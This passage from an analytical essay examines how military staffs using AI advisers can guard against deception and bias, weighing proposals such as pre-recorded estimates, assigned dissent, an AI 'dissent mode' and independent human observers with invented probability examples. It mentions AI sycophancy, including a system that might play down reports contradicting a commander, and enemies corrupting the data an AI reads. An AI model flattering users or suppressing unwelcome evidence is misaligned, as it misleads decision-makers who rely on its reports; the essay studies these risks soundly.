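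The evidence that the method works is weak. The most favourable study, published in 2000, found that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another.

#### The defenders' reply

That mixed result appears in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce that is sympathetic to such methods. (Bruce is the former CIA officer mentioned earlier.) Supporters argue that the trials didn't reproduce working conditions, where analysts use the method in groups and over longer periods. Apart from accuracy, they value the written table because it lets a colleague or commander see how the analyst reached a conclusion and challenge it.

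In a small sample of intelligence publications, Artner and colleagues found that publications that used structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes than the rest. That is encouraging, but careful analysts may be more likely to use the techniques. Artner and colleagues also acknowledge that American agencies had made little effort to find out whether the techniques improved their work.

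Dhami and colleagues reply that a method which doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. They have a good case against the scoring, but their experiment couldn't test the step that mattered most at the river, which was thinking of the feint, because it gave the analysts all four possible answers. The analysts were also told that a truth serum had made the captive's information accurate, so they had no deception to detect. Dhami and colleagues do describe earlier experiments with 27 junior engineers, in which people using the method didn't consistently think of more explanations than people using two other techniques.

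A staff could therefore write down the possibility of a feint, and what it would expect to see if there were one, without adopting the scoring rules. Other research that Dhami and colleagues cite supports a simple version of this. People were less inclined to dismiss conflicting evidence after researchers asked them to imagine how they would respond if that evidence pointed the other way.

### Proposals for staffs that use AI

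Kwik's warning about military "yes-men" and the one in *PLA Daily* are reasons for armed forces to change how staffs use AI, but neither source includes a trial of a remedy. Srivatsan makes the most detailed proposals, also without testing them, and calls for a pilot in one joint command. Some evidence from other fields is relevant to whether these proposals would work.

#### Committing to a view in advance

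An officer who records her own estimate before consulting the AI can see afterwards how much its advice changed her estimate. Participants in the aircraft-identification experiments, including the West Point cadets, always answered before they received advice. Since no group saw the advice first, the results don't show whether answering first protected anyone. Recording an estimate first could even backfire, because Heuer observed that once analysts commit themselves in writing, they and their organisation have an interest in defending the original judgement.

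A file of such records would also show how often the AI agreed with officers who turned out to be wrong. That rate largely determines how strongly the AI's agreement supports an officer's view. If the AI had agreed in 24 of 40 such cases, the staff could estimate the rate at 60%, give or take 15 percentage points. But staffs don't always learn who was right, and a peacetime file might not show how the rate changes when an enemy is supplying some of the reports.

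Srivatsan wants commanders to name, before an operation, observable conditions that would prove the plan's core assumptions wrong. This should make it harder to explain those conditions away when they appear, as Israeli officers explained away Hamas's training in 2023. But staff would have to be asked specifically for signs that the assumptions are wrong. In the tribes experiment, 18 of the trained analysts suggested a total of 68 things to watch for. Only 19 would have counted against their conclusion, while 22 would have supported it and 27 could have done either.

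#### Assigned dissent

Srivatsan also proposes a "Red Cell Officer" who could bypass the normal chain of command and would have to certify that the staff had considered the case against the plan. Intelligence agencies have long used devil's advocates for similar purposes, and Heuer listed them among the ways to break a fixed view. But academic studies cited by Artner and colleagues found that a devil's advocate doesn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes makes them more confident in the view they already preferred. A commander may feel that she has dealt with an objection once somebody has read it out.

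Srivatsan also proposes a "dissent mode", in which the AI argues against the commander's preferred course of action. An AI told to object will do so whether the commander is right or wrong, so the objection alone has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change her confidence. Only the evidence the AI finds can help her, and it may find little that does if the enemy produced much of the evidence available to it.

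Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle gives some reason to doubt Srivatsan's proposal. Choosing sequences to contradict people's guesses, which is roughly what Srivatsan wants, was not clearly better than choosing ones to confirm them, and random examples worked much better than either. An AI that showed a fair sample of the evidence might therefore help more than one that argued the opposite case, although a number puzzle is weak evidence about military advice. Whether trained analysts would do better with a dissenting AI is still unknown.

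Srivatsan also wants systems to raise a warning when their output matches the user's preferences too closely. Under the invented figures used earlier for the adviser, a warning at every agreement would go off in 81% of the commander's consultations. She would be right in more than three-quarters of those, so she would soon learn to ignore the warning.

His suggestion that software should slow down important decisions has a similar practical difficulty. People correct fewer of an AI's errors when correcting them takes extra effort, so any delay would need to make the AI's answer harder to approve but no harder to challenge.

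#### People on the ground

Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, expects AI-generated falsehoods to flood the online sources that military systems use. He wants the armed forces to use AI to detect the falsehoods, but also to rely more on people who can see events first-hand. Soldiers would write structured analyses instead of only passing on observations, and academics would work alongside front-line units. He reports no trial of these measures, and he is more concerned that armies misunderstand local societies than that they misjudge where an attack will come.

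The statistical case for an independent observer is still strong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone watching the southern bank would report preparations 70% of the time if the attack were coming there and 10% if it were not. Such a report would be seven times as likely if the attack were coming in the south, so it would lower the staff's confidence in a northern attack from 70% to 25%. A second AI that reads the same files as the first can't provide evidence that strong.

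However, the observer has to be independent. In 1944 the Germans had human sources in Britain, but the British controlled them. Krohley also wants to feed these human reports into the military's AI systems. If the commander sees only the AI's summary of them, a sycophantic system could play down a report that contradicts her, so she would need to receive some of them directly.

#### Exercises that include deception

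Srivatsan recommends including deception in exercises, a recommendation also made in the earlier article in *PLA Daily*. In the wargames he proposes, organisers would feed the AI contradictory data and commanders would reward planners for finding its failures. The night exercise at Zhurihe shows that such training is possible, although the published account doesn't cover whether the losing side did better the next time.

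Some evidence from outside the military suggests that practice can reduce bias. Dhami and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single session with an interactive video game reduced confirmation bias for at least two months. The game explained the bias and gave players personal feedback, which a wargame could also do. But Heuer reported that warnings alone seldom remove a bias, so an exercise that only told officers about sycophancy might achieve little.

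Exercises in which the AI's information is always corrupt would teach officers to reject all its advice. Organisers could avoid this by including deception in only some exercises, chosen at random, and scoring officers on the true reports they rejected as well as the false ones they accepted. If some staffs worked without AI, organisers could also measure whether AI made deception more likely to succeed.

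### The cost of suspicion

Officers who expect deception will find it even where there is none. Heuer thought deception an attractive explanation because it makes confusing events look orderly and lets people attribute cunning to their enemies. It is also nearly impossible to disprove, since an analyst can treat any contrary evidence as part of the trick. Most armies in Whaley's collection that obtained genuine enemy plans dismissed them as fakes.

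The CIA's treatment of Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector, shows how long the damage from excessive suspicion can last. James Angleton, the agency's chief of counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, had what Bruce calls an exaggerated picture of all-pervasive Soviet deception. Suspicions that Nosenko was part of a Soviet "master plot" persisted for a decade. After Angleton's forced retirement, the CIA's operations officers were so weary of such theories that they resisted the counterdeception work of the 1980s.

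Even a fairly accurate check can discard more true reports than false ones. Suppose the staff at the river receives 1,000 reports, of which the enemy planted 20 (invented numbers again). A check that rejects 80% of the planted reports and 10% of the true ones will discard 16 planted reports and 98 true ones. If the staff is most suspicious of reports that contradict its beliefs, it will discard many of the true reports pointing south.

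Suspicion of the AI itself can also be expensive. Suppose a staff working alone would identify the real crossing 60% of the time. With the AI, it would do so 75% of the time if the enemy had not corrupted what the system reads, and 40% of the time if it had. If p is the chance that the enemy has done so, the staff should keep the system as long as

0.75(1 − p) + 0.40p > 0.60

which holds when p is below about 43%. No staff will know these figures precisely, but the comparison shows why evidence that an AI can be deceived is not enough to justify giving it up. If the real risk were 10%, a staff that stopped using the system out of fear would lower its chance of finding the crossing from 71.5% to 60%. The enemy would benefit from that without having planted a single report.
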